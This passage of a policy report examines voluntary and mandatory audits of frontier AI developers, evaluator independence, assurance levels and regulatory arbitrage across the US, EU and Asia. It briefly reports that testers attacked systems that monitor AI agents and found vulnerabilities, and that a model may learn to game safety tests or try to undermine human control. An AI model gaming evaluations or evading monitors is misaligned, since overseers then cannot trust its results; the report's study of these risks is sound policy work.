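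Publication delays are easier to defend. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for assessors ask for time to fix problems before they become public. Announcing a working method of getting weapons advice from a model could help someone use it, so Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* gives developers advance notice of security flaws. The policy treats flaws in a model's behavior separately, which is useful because a developer has much less reason to delay publishing a finding that its model flatters users.

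### Whether staff can speak to evaluators

An evaluator inside a company still needs employees to explain which data matter and where the problems are. In October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company and the researchers disagree about why.

OpenAI fired three safety researchers over what it called a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It did not publicly explain what the researchers had done.

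The researchers accused OpenAI of putting corporate interests before safety. Korbak said he was told, without further details, that he was dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three wrote that Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. They also feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

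Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. A company can have a good reason to dismiss someone who shares secrets carelessly, even with an invited evaluator. But the effect on other employees is much the same either way. Employees who don't know what they may tell an evaluator will tend to say much less than they are allowed to. Suppose an engineer has $3 million in unvested shares and thinks a frank conversation with an evaluator carries a 2% chance of dismissal. The expected loss is $60,000, and the engineer gains nothing personally by talking.

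It would help if the company stated in writing what employees may share, or presumed that anything they tell an approved evaluator is authorized. OpenAI has at least recognized the problem, since the protocols it published the following month have a section on employee discussions. Evaluators should disclose in their reports whether managers sat in on interviews and whether anyone declined to talk. In the Karachi factory, workers said they had been forced to lie to the auditors, but nothing in the certificate indicated this.

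### Four levels of assurance

Voluntary audits vary so much that "independently assessed" means very little on its own. Brundage and colleagues proposed the AI Assurance Levels to distinguish them. Level 1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems, in which the auditor takes much of what the developer says on trust. If the developer passes, a reader can conclude that its claims about those systems were accurate at the time, provided that it was honest with the auditor.

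At levels 2 and 3, auditors see progressively more of the company beyond the tested system and rely less on its claims, so readers can draw conclusions about its general practices. Level 4 requires continuous verification that would catch a developer trying to deceive the auditor. It is the only level at which a rival company or foreign government could reasonably rely on the result without trusting the developer. Brundage and colleagues suggested level 1 as a starting point for frontier developers in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

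On this scale, Transluce's six-week pilot looks like level 1. METR's work at Anthropic seems closer to level 2, because it covers internal data and interviews as well as models. Both are nowhere near level 4, because a few auditors cannot rule out that a company of thousands is hiding something.

A higher level also cannot make up for a lack of good tests. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to talk of "auditing" the risk of losing control of AI. Companies rarely make standardized claims that someone could verify or falsify, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Even a good score may only show that training has taught the model to game the test. Cotra works for METR but wrote in a personal capacity, and is arguing against overrating their own profession. The Center for Democracy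 and Technology has also warned that reliable evaluations are hard to build.

If Cotra is right, redactions do more harm in AI audits than in financial audits. Readers of a financial audit don't need to see the invoices, because auditors agree on how to check them. When evaluation methods are still in dispute, other researchers need to see the evidence to judge whether the evaluator's methods work.

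### Who would check the evaluators

No inspectors examine METR, Apollo Research or Transluce the way they examine American audit firms. Proposals for such oversight predate the current arrangements. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) studied how audits work in finance, health and environmental protection. They concluded that audits alone were unlikely to hold AI developers accountable, and argued for supporting institutions, including a board to oversee auditors.

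Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* that publishing more audit standards could do harm, because inconsistent standards would multiply and quickly go out of date. They called for a permanent board to develop and keep revising audit methods, and for audits to cover the whole development process as well as the final product.

A standards board could reduce the disagreement over methods that worries Cotra, while an oversight board could catch an evaluator that ignored the standards. The evidence for oversight is stronger, because inspections made investors noticeably more responsive to audited earnings. But inspectors need standards to inspect against, so an oversight board created now might have to begin with simpler matters, such as conflicts of interest, record-keeping and security. METR disclosed two security incidents in its *Updates*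 in 2026, including the theft of a key that gave access to public models. METR believes that no sensitive information was exposed, and an oversight board could check this independently.

Evaluators have begun to regulate themselves through an association called the AI Evaluator Forum. It has published AEF-1, a standard for the minimum conditions of an independent evaluation, which Transluce will use to document its working conditions at OpenAI. A shared standard makes evaluations easier to compare. However, American audit firms also regulated themselves before the scandals that led to the PCAOB.

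Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose their financial ties to developers, and cooling-off periods for people who move between the two. OpenAI's protocols cover both subjects, while the Illinois law does not cover job moves. These measures matter even when the developer pays the evaluator nothing, because the evaluator may still hope for a job there.

### The case for relying on the market

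The best argument for leaving audits voluntary is that good developers will want them and everyone else will have to follow, without any action by a regulator. Suppose that three developers' systems are 90%, 70% and 40% likely to be safe, but customers cannot tell them apart and assume 67% for each. The first developer gains by publishing an honest audit. Customers then assume 55% for each of the other two, so the second has a reason to publish as well. Customers can then infer that the third developer has no audit because its system is less likely to be safe.

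Events in 2026 give this some support. Altman's pledge followed Amodei's, and METR was already investigating Anthropic more than a year before Illinois's audit requirement takes effect. OpenAI went from approving every publication to giving Transluce editorial control of its report. METR also published accounts of two exercises, one at each company, in which testers spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor AI agents and discovered new vulnerabilities. New York's mandatory bias audits rarely revealed anything as awkward.

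Trusted auditors also benefit from their reputations in older audit markets, but the Big Four's standing in countries with weak investor protection suggests that a firm can benefit from its name even when buyers don't check its work.

The argument holds only if customers notice when an audit is missing and can compare the ones that exist. Anthropic's and OpenAI's audit arrangements cover different questions and give auditors different access, so a customer would struggle to rank the companies from the reports. A developer can also satisfy a casual reader with a narrow assessment, which is much cheaper than a thorough one.

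Anthropic attributed its announcement to its own September commitment and to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. It did not mention demands from insurers or customers. They may be asking for audits in private, but rivalry and politics are enough to explain the timing. The money for audits does not come from the market either. METR, which relies on donations, reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Nothing suggests that customers would pay for its work if donors lost interest.

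In theory, insurers should be the most demanding readers of audits, since they lose money when an audit is wrong. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a $10 billion disaster, and a $5 million annual audit would cut this to 0.9%. An insurer liable for the full loss would save an average of $10 million a year and should insist on the audit. If the policy pays out at most $100 million, the insurer saves only $100,000 a year and has no financial reason to require the audit. Victims bear the remaining losses unless they can successfully sue the developer. Insurance is therefore more likely to encourage audits of everyday harms, such as faulty advice to customers, than of the catastrophes that most worry METR.

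A further weakness is that developers can withdraw. In the earlier illustration, a reader who thinks a system is 70% likely to be safe lowers that estimate to 13% after the system fails an audit by a strict auditor. Suppose that half of all developers volunteer for such an audit, regardless of how safe their systems are, and quietly end it whenever they expect to fail. Readers would then consider a system with no published audit 58% likely to be safe, rather than 13%, because they could not distinguish developers that had withdrawn from those that had never volunteered.

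If readers knew that a developer had ended an audit for this reason, they would immediately revise their estimate to 13%, and the developer would gain nothing by withdrawing. The most valuable term in a voluntary agreement may therefore be the evaluator's right to speak about the agreement itself. Apollo calls these "meta-transparency" rights and got OpenAI's consent to publicly explain the limits of its work. Transluce will list the access it requested, which requests OpenAI declined, and how those refusals affected its conclusions. A right to announce that the developer had ended the work early, and to say what remained unfinished, would make withdrawal much less attractive without any change in the law.

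## Whether AI developers can choose a lenient place to be audited

AI laws generally apply to any company that serves users in the jurisdiction, so moving abroad would not free a developer from most of them. A developer has a better chance of avoiding strict scrutiny by picking a lenient auditor, narrowing what the auditor examines, holding a product back from a strict market, or offering an audit made for one law as proof of compliance with another. These are all forms of regulatory arbitrage, which means arranging to fall under a more lenient jurisdiction, auditor or rulebook.

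There appears to be no documented case of an AI developer choosing to be audited in a more lenient country. This is weak evidence that developers wouldn't do it, because so few of them have faced a compulsory audit.

### Moving the company

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a survey of ways to avoid the EU's AI Act, notes that the Act can apply to any provider whose systems affect the EU market, wherever the provider has its offices. South Korea's AI Basic Act covers conduct abroad that affects Korean users or the Korean market, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act*. From January 2027, a large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement before it can develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois (Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026)).

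A developer that moved to Singapore would therefore still have duties in all three places unless it stopped doing business in them. Moving is also expensive. *Regulatory Migration to Europe* (2026) argues that sellers of crypto tokens could easily shift to Europe when American enforcement tightened in 2017, because token sales were designed to be mobile. A frontier developer needs data centers, electricity and specialized staff, which are much harder to move.

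Governments have difficulty enforcing these laws against a company with no local office. *Red Teaming AI Policy* cites lawyers in Italy and South Korea who had little leverage over websites hosted in the United States. South Korea requires large foreign AI companies, including OpenAI and Google, to appoint a local representative (Asia Business Daily, *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*). Officials can question a representative, but they probably have more leverage if they can restrict access to the company's product. In February 2025, South Korea's privacy regulator announced a suspension of new downloads of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek over possible breaches of data protection law.

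Location matters more for models that a developer uses only internally. The AI Act mostly does not cover research and development before a model reaches the market. Illinois will require large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. But a developer that kept its strongest model in-house in a country without such a rule might never have to show it to an outsider. This gap is serious because dangerous behavior can arise well before release, as Apollo argued about the Hugging Face break-in.

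Developers have occasionally threatened to leave a jurisdiction. In May 2023, Sam Altman suggested that OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, then said within days that it had no plans to leave. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that OpenAI has also warned that regulatory arbitrage will push AI development toward places with minimal oversight, but the paper disputes how much safety rules slow developers down. The warning is more plausible for new research sites than for sales, since a company can put its next laboratory anywhere but has to sell in Europe to reach European customers.

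### Keeping a product out of a strict market

Some developers have withheld products from the EU. In 2024, Apple held back its Apple Intelligence features, citing a competition law, and released them on European iPhones the following spring. Meta withheld new Llama models that could process images, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. Neither company cited an audit requirement. The closest case involving audits is an employer that stopped using automated hiring tools for jobs in New York but kept using them elsewhere.

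Withholding a product from a market makes sense only if the market is worth less than the cost of complying. Suppose an audit costs $5 million and delays a launch by two months. A developer that expects $300 million a year in European profit would lose about $55 million in the first year by complying, and should still enter. One that expects $4 million a year would lose more than a full year's profit, and might wait.

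Withholding a product from a strict market is a fairly honest way to avoid a strict audit, because nobody there receives a misleading certificate. Customers in that market go without the product, though, and users elsewhere may be worse off if they get it without an audit.

### Choosing an auditor or a country within the market

If a market accepts certificates from many assessors, a company can look for a lenient one without losing any customers. Under the AI Act, developers whose systems need a notified body can choose one in any member state, as makers of medical devices can.

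Regulatory sandboxes, in which a developer tests a system under a national authority's supervision before selling it, offer a similar choice. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) predicts "sandbox arbitrage", in which developers pick the country whose sandbox looks least strict. Developers have an incentive to do this because the Act tells notified bodies and regulators to take a favorable view of the report a developer gets at the end. But the prediction is based on experience with other kinds of regulation, and coordination between the national authorities might prevent this.

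The closest thing to a documented case of audit shopping is X's replacement of FTI with BDO. FTI had given X a failing result on systemic risk, and BDO reached no conclusion on it. But X has not said that it wanted a more lenient auditor, and BDO was following advice that most other auditors had already followed. The switch also took place within one legal regime, so it shows that a company has little need for a foreign venue if it can choose its auditor at home.

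### Shrinking the audit

A developer can keep the same auditor and country but give the auditor less to examine. *Red Teaming AI Policy* describes a company that puts a human decision-maker between an AI system and the final decision, then argues that the output comes from a person and falls outside the Act. It also notes that Workday, which sells hiring software, has proposed rules covering only AI that is a "controlling" factor in a decision. That wording resembles the definition that let many New York employers consider themselves exempt.

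Regulators can prevent this by checking how a company classifies its system. South Korea's law requires companies to decide for themselves, before launch, whether a system is "high-impact", though they can ask the science ministry to confirm the classification. In November 2026, lawyers were still complaining that it was unclear who owed which duties (김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*).

Developers can also limit outside scrutiny by refusing to sign the EU's Code of Practice, which commits signatories to outside evaluation. Meta's refusal is the clearest recorded step by a major developer away from such evaluation, although Meta may have had other objections to the Code.

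### Rules in four Asian countries

| | Must an outsider audit AI systems? | Main pressure on developers |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | No | Small fines, mostly deferred in 2026, and orders to suspend a service |
| Japan | No | Government guidance, without penalties |
| Singapore | No general requirement | Rules for particular sectors, and voluntary testing |
| China | Not in general, but regulators can order an outside audit of how a company handles personal data | Filing with the regulator before launch, and penalties under data law |

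South Korea's law took effect in January 2026. Its list of high-impact uses includes hiring and loan decisions, according to the translation in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). Companies that offer such systems must manage risks, keep records and ensure human oversight. But they only have to "endeavor" to assess the effects on people's rights, and the law's article on verification and certification provides support for these services but doesn't require companies to use them (Korea Legislation Research Institute). The government is supposed to give preference to assessed products when it buys high-impact AI, which may influence some companies more than the law's fines do.

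The maximum fine under South Korea's AI Basic Act is 30 million won, or about $21,000. One of the thresholds for needing a local representative is $662 million in annual revenue, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, and the maximum fine is about 0.003% of that. The ministry is deferring most fines and investigations for at least a year, except in cases of serious harm. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes official documents that describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium". The ministry can order a company to suspend a dangerous service (Cooley, 2026), but under this law the penalty for ignoring the order is also a small fine.

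*Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) describes Japan's 2025 law as relying on guidance, cooperation and international norms. Singapore adapts its rules to particular sectors and uses. In 2025, its voluntary Global AI Assurance Pilot matched companies that used generative AI with specialist outside testers.

China is a poor choice for a developer seeking lenient oversight. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* calls the idea of a Chinese "wild west" in AI largely a myth. Providers of many public chatbots must complete a security assessment and file with the regulator before launch, so they cannot choose a more lenient regulator. However, much of the assessment concerns whether the chatbot's answers are politically acceptable, so approval is weak evidence of safety in other respects.

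China's rules on personal-data audits are closer to the audits that other countries are considering. They took effect in May 2025 and cover automated decision-making, including whether its results are fair. Hao (2025), in *Administrative Measures for Personal Information Protection Compliance Audits*, translates the main duties:

- A company that handles the data of more than 10 million people must have an audit at least every two years, but its own staff can do it.
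- The authorities can order an outside audit if the company's activities are especially risky, or after a leak affecting more than a million people.
- The company pays for an ordered audit, and the authorities receive the signed report.
- The same auditor may not audit the same company more than three times in a row.

At one audit every two years, the rotation rule lets an auditor serve a client for about six years, compared with ten for online platforms in the EU and no limit in Illinois. Rotation ends long relationships between auditors and clients, but the next auditor may be just as lenient. China requires no special license for these auditors, and it dropped a plan to publish an official list of recommended firms based on annual evaluations, according to Morrison Foerster's *China Data Privacy* (2025). The measures apply to audits conducted in China, and the regulator had not explained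 how foreign companies should comply.

A country without audits gives a developer no certificate to show customers elsewhere, so Japan is less of a worry than a country that issues respectable-looking certificates but never checks the auditors. The harm such a country could do depends on who accepts its certificates.

### Using one audit under another law

Developers have good reason to want their audits accepted in several places, since repeating the same tests for each government wastes the time of scarce experts. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed California's two audit laws partly because they might add to regulatory fragmentation, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

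To limit duplication, SB 813 requires California's Government Operations Agency to let people reuse, where practicable, reports and audits prepared for "substantially similar requirements", according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). These documents must also meet the requirements of the section containing the clause, which covers how the agency designates independent verification organizations (IVOs). The clause therefore mainly helps an auditor that has already passed a similar review elsewhere. It does not require the agency to accept a foreign audit as proof that a model is safe.

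A lenient audit could still get some help from the clause. Suppose that an audit firm in a lax country gave a developer's model a pass after reading the company's documents, without testing the model. The country's accreditation body approved the firm after reading its policies, without watching it work. The firm now applies to become an IVO in California and submits both the accreditation review and the audit report. Several checks could stop it:

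- **Similarity.** If the accreditation body asked only for proof of insurance, its requirements are not substantially similar to California's. But if it copied California's wording on expertise and conflicts of interest, the firm passes this check, because the clause compares requirements and not how strictly anyone enforced them.
- **California's own criteria.** The agency must consider whether the firm has enough technical experts and can assess AI risks. An audit without any tests should count against it, but an official who reads only the accreditation body's favorable conclusion would not notice.
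- **Documents.** Applicants must supply whatever the agency needs to verify their claims. The working papers would show that nobody tested the model. This is probably the best check, but someone at the agency has to ask for the papers and understand them.
- **Later discipline.** The agency will be able to suspend an IVO for poor documentation or misrepresentation. By then, customers may have relied on its work for years.

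Even if California registers the audit firm, the developer can do little with the old report under state law. From 2029, an audit tied to state law must come from a registered auditor and include the auditor's signed statement that it followed California's rules, which the old report lacks. In a lawsuit, SB 813's clause on evidence would cover the report only if the audit had followed a standard identified under the act.

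The weak point is that SB 813 does not clearly prevent a developer from truthfully advertising that a California-designated organization audited its model, even if the audit came before the designation and followed another country's rules. The agency must publish a statement that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system, but few customers will read it.

With the figures from the earlier illustration, a customer who trusts the California label would be 92% confident that the system was safe, when only 73% confidence was justified. If a second team reran some of the tests and caught half of the unsafe systems that the lax auditor had passed, passing both checks would justify about 85% confidence. Rerunning a sample of tests would therefore restore much of the lost assurance and cost less than a full new audit.

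Illinois has a tighter rule. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the state accepts only one substitute for its own audit, which is compliance with a designated federal standard whose audits must be at least as rigorous, so a Korean or European audit cannot replace the Illinois one. But Illinois does not license auditors, so a developer could hire the same lenient firm that audited it abroad to do the Illinois audit.

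### Mutual recognition agreements

Governments can also agree to accept one another's assessors. Under a traditional mutual recognition agreement, an assessor in the exporting country checks products against the importing country's rules. Exporters therefore can use a lenient assessor at home but still can't avoid the importing country's rules.

The AI Act allows assessors outside the EU to do the work of notified bodies if their country has an agreement with the EU and they meet the Act's requirements or equivalent ones. The EU already has such agreements with Japan and the United States, but these cover older kinds of product, such as telecommunications equipment. No agreement appears to cover assessments under the AI Act yet.

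An AI agreement would recreate the problem the EU had with medical devices, because the foreign government would supervise assessors whose mistakes mostly harmed people in Europe. It would be quite risky unless European experts could join the inspections, as they do for devices.

In 2023, Singapore and the US standards agency NIST published a "crosswalk" that shows which parts of their AI frameworks correspond. It helps companies reuse their paperwork, but it doesn't require either government to accept an auditor's conclusions.

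### A race to the bottom or a Brussels effect

If companies could freely choose where to be audited, countries might lower their standards to compete for the business. *The Brussels Effect* (2020), by the legal scholar Anu Bradford, describes the opposite process, in which the rules of a large, strict market shape what companies do elsewhere. *EU Digital Regulation and Guatemala* (2025) divides this process into two stages. Guatemalan companies first follow EU rules to keep their European customers. They then lobby their own government to adopt the same rules so that local competitors face the same costs.

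A Brussels effect needs a market too large to abandon, strict rules, and a regulator able to enforce them. The rules must also apply to something that cannot easily move, such as sales to consumers, and following one standard everywhere must be cheaper for a company than following several. A race to the bottom is more likely when companies can switch venue cheaply and other jurisdictions accept the certificates without checking them. It is also more likely when readers can't tell a strict certificate from a lenient one.

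The cost of running separate standards may determine which audits spread. Suppose strict controls cost a developer $40 million a year worldwide, or $15 million in the EU alone. If keeping the two systems apart costs $30 million, splitting them costs $45 million in total, so applying the strict controls everywhere is cheaper. If separation costs only $10 million, splitting is cheaper, at $25 million.

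A company can't easily vary its security for a model's files, or its rules about who approves a release, from country to country, so a strict audit of the whole company could improve its conduct everywhere. Product features are easier to vary, as Apple and Meta showed by withholding features from Europe, so a strict audit of one feature in one market may do little for users elsewhere.

The experience so far is mixed. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois share a template, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes, but the audit requirement has not spread beyond Illinois. South Korea modeled its law on the EU's but made it less strict, and Park describes how the ministry's detailed rules softened it further. Those rules shifted protection from people affected by AI to "users", including companies that deploy it. On that reading, a bank that buys loan software may have more protection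 than the applicant it rejects.

Korea's case suggests that a law's text spreads more easily than its enforcement. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) makes a related criticism of the Brussels effect, that companies may follow European rules only to manage risk, without necessarily sharing the values behind them. Such a company would probably copy the paperwork of a European audit and skip whatever its own government doesn't check.

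Companies' lobbying is hard to interpret. OpenAI supported both California laws and urged Congress to adopt mandatory national safety requirements, according to Xinhua. A large company might do this because it has already paid to comply with strict rules and new competitors have not, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). But it might also hope that a national law would be weaker than the state laws it replaced. Amazon's cloud division praised South Korea for putting guidance ahead of punishment and called for rules based on international standards (심 (2026), in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례*). A common standard would reduce arbitrage between jurisdictions, but the standard itself could be lenient.

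The EU's AI Act does not require audits of frontier developers, so it provides little basis for an international model. Illinois does require them, and its audit could become that model because the reports will be public everywhere. Illinois has less than 4% of the US population, but a developer would find it awkward to cut off one American state while its competitors stayed. Weak enforcement is a bigger obstacle than the state's size, since a developer that stayed but skipped its first audit would risk a fine of at most $1 million.
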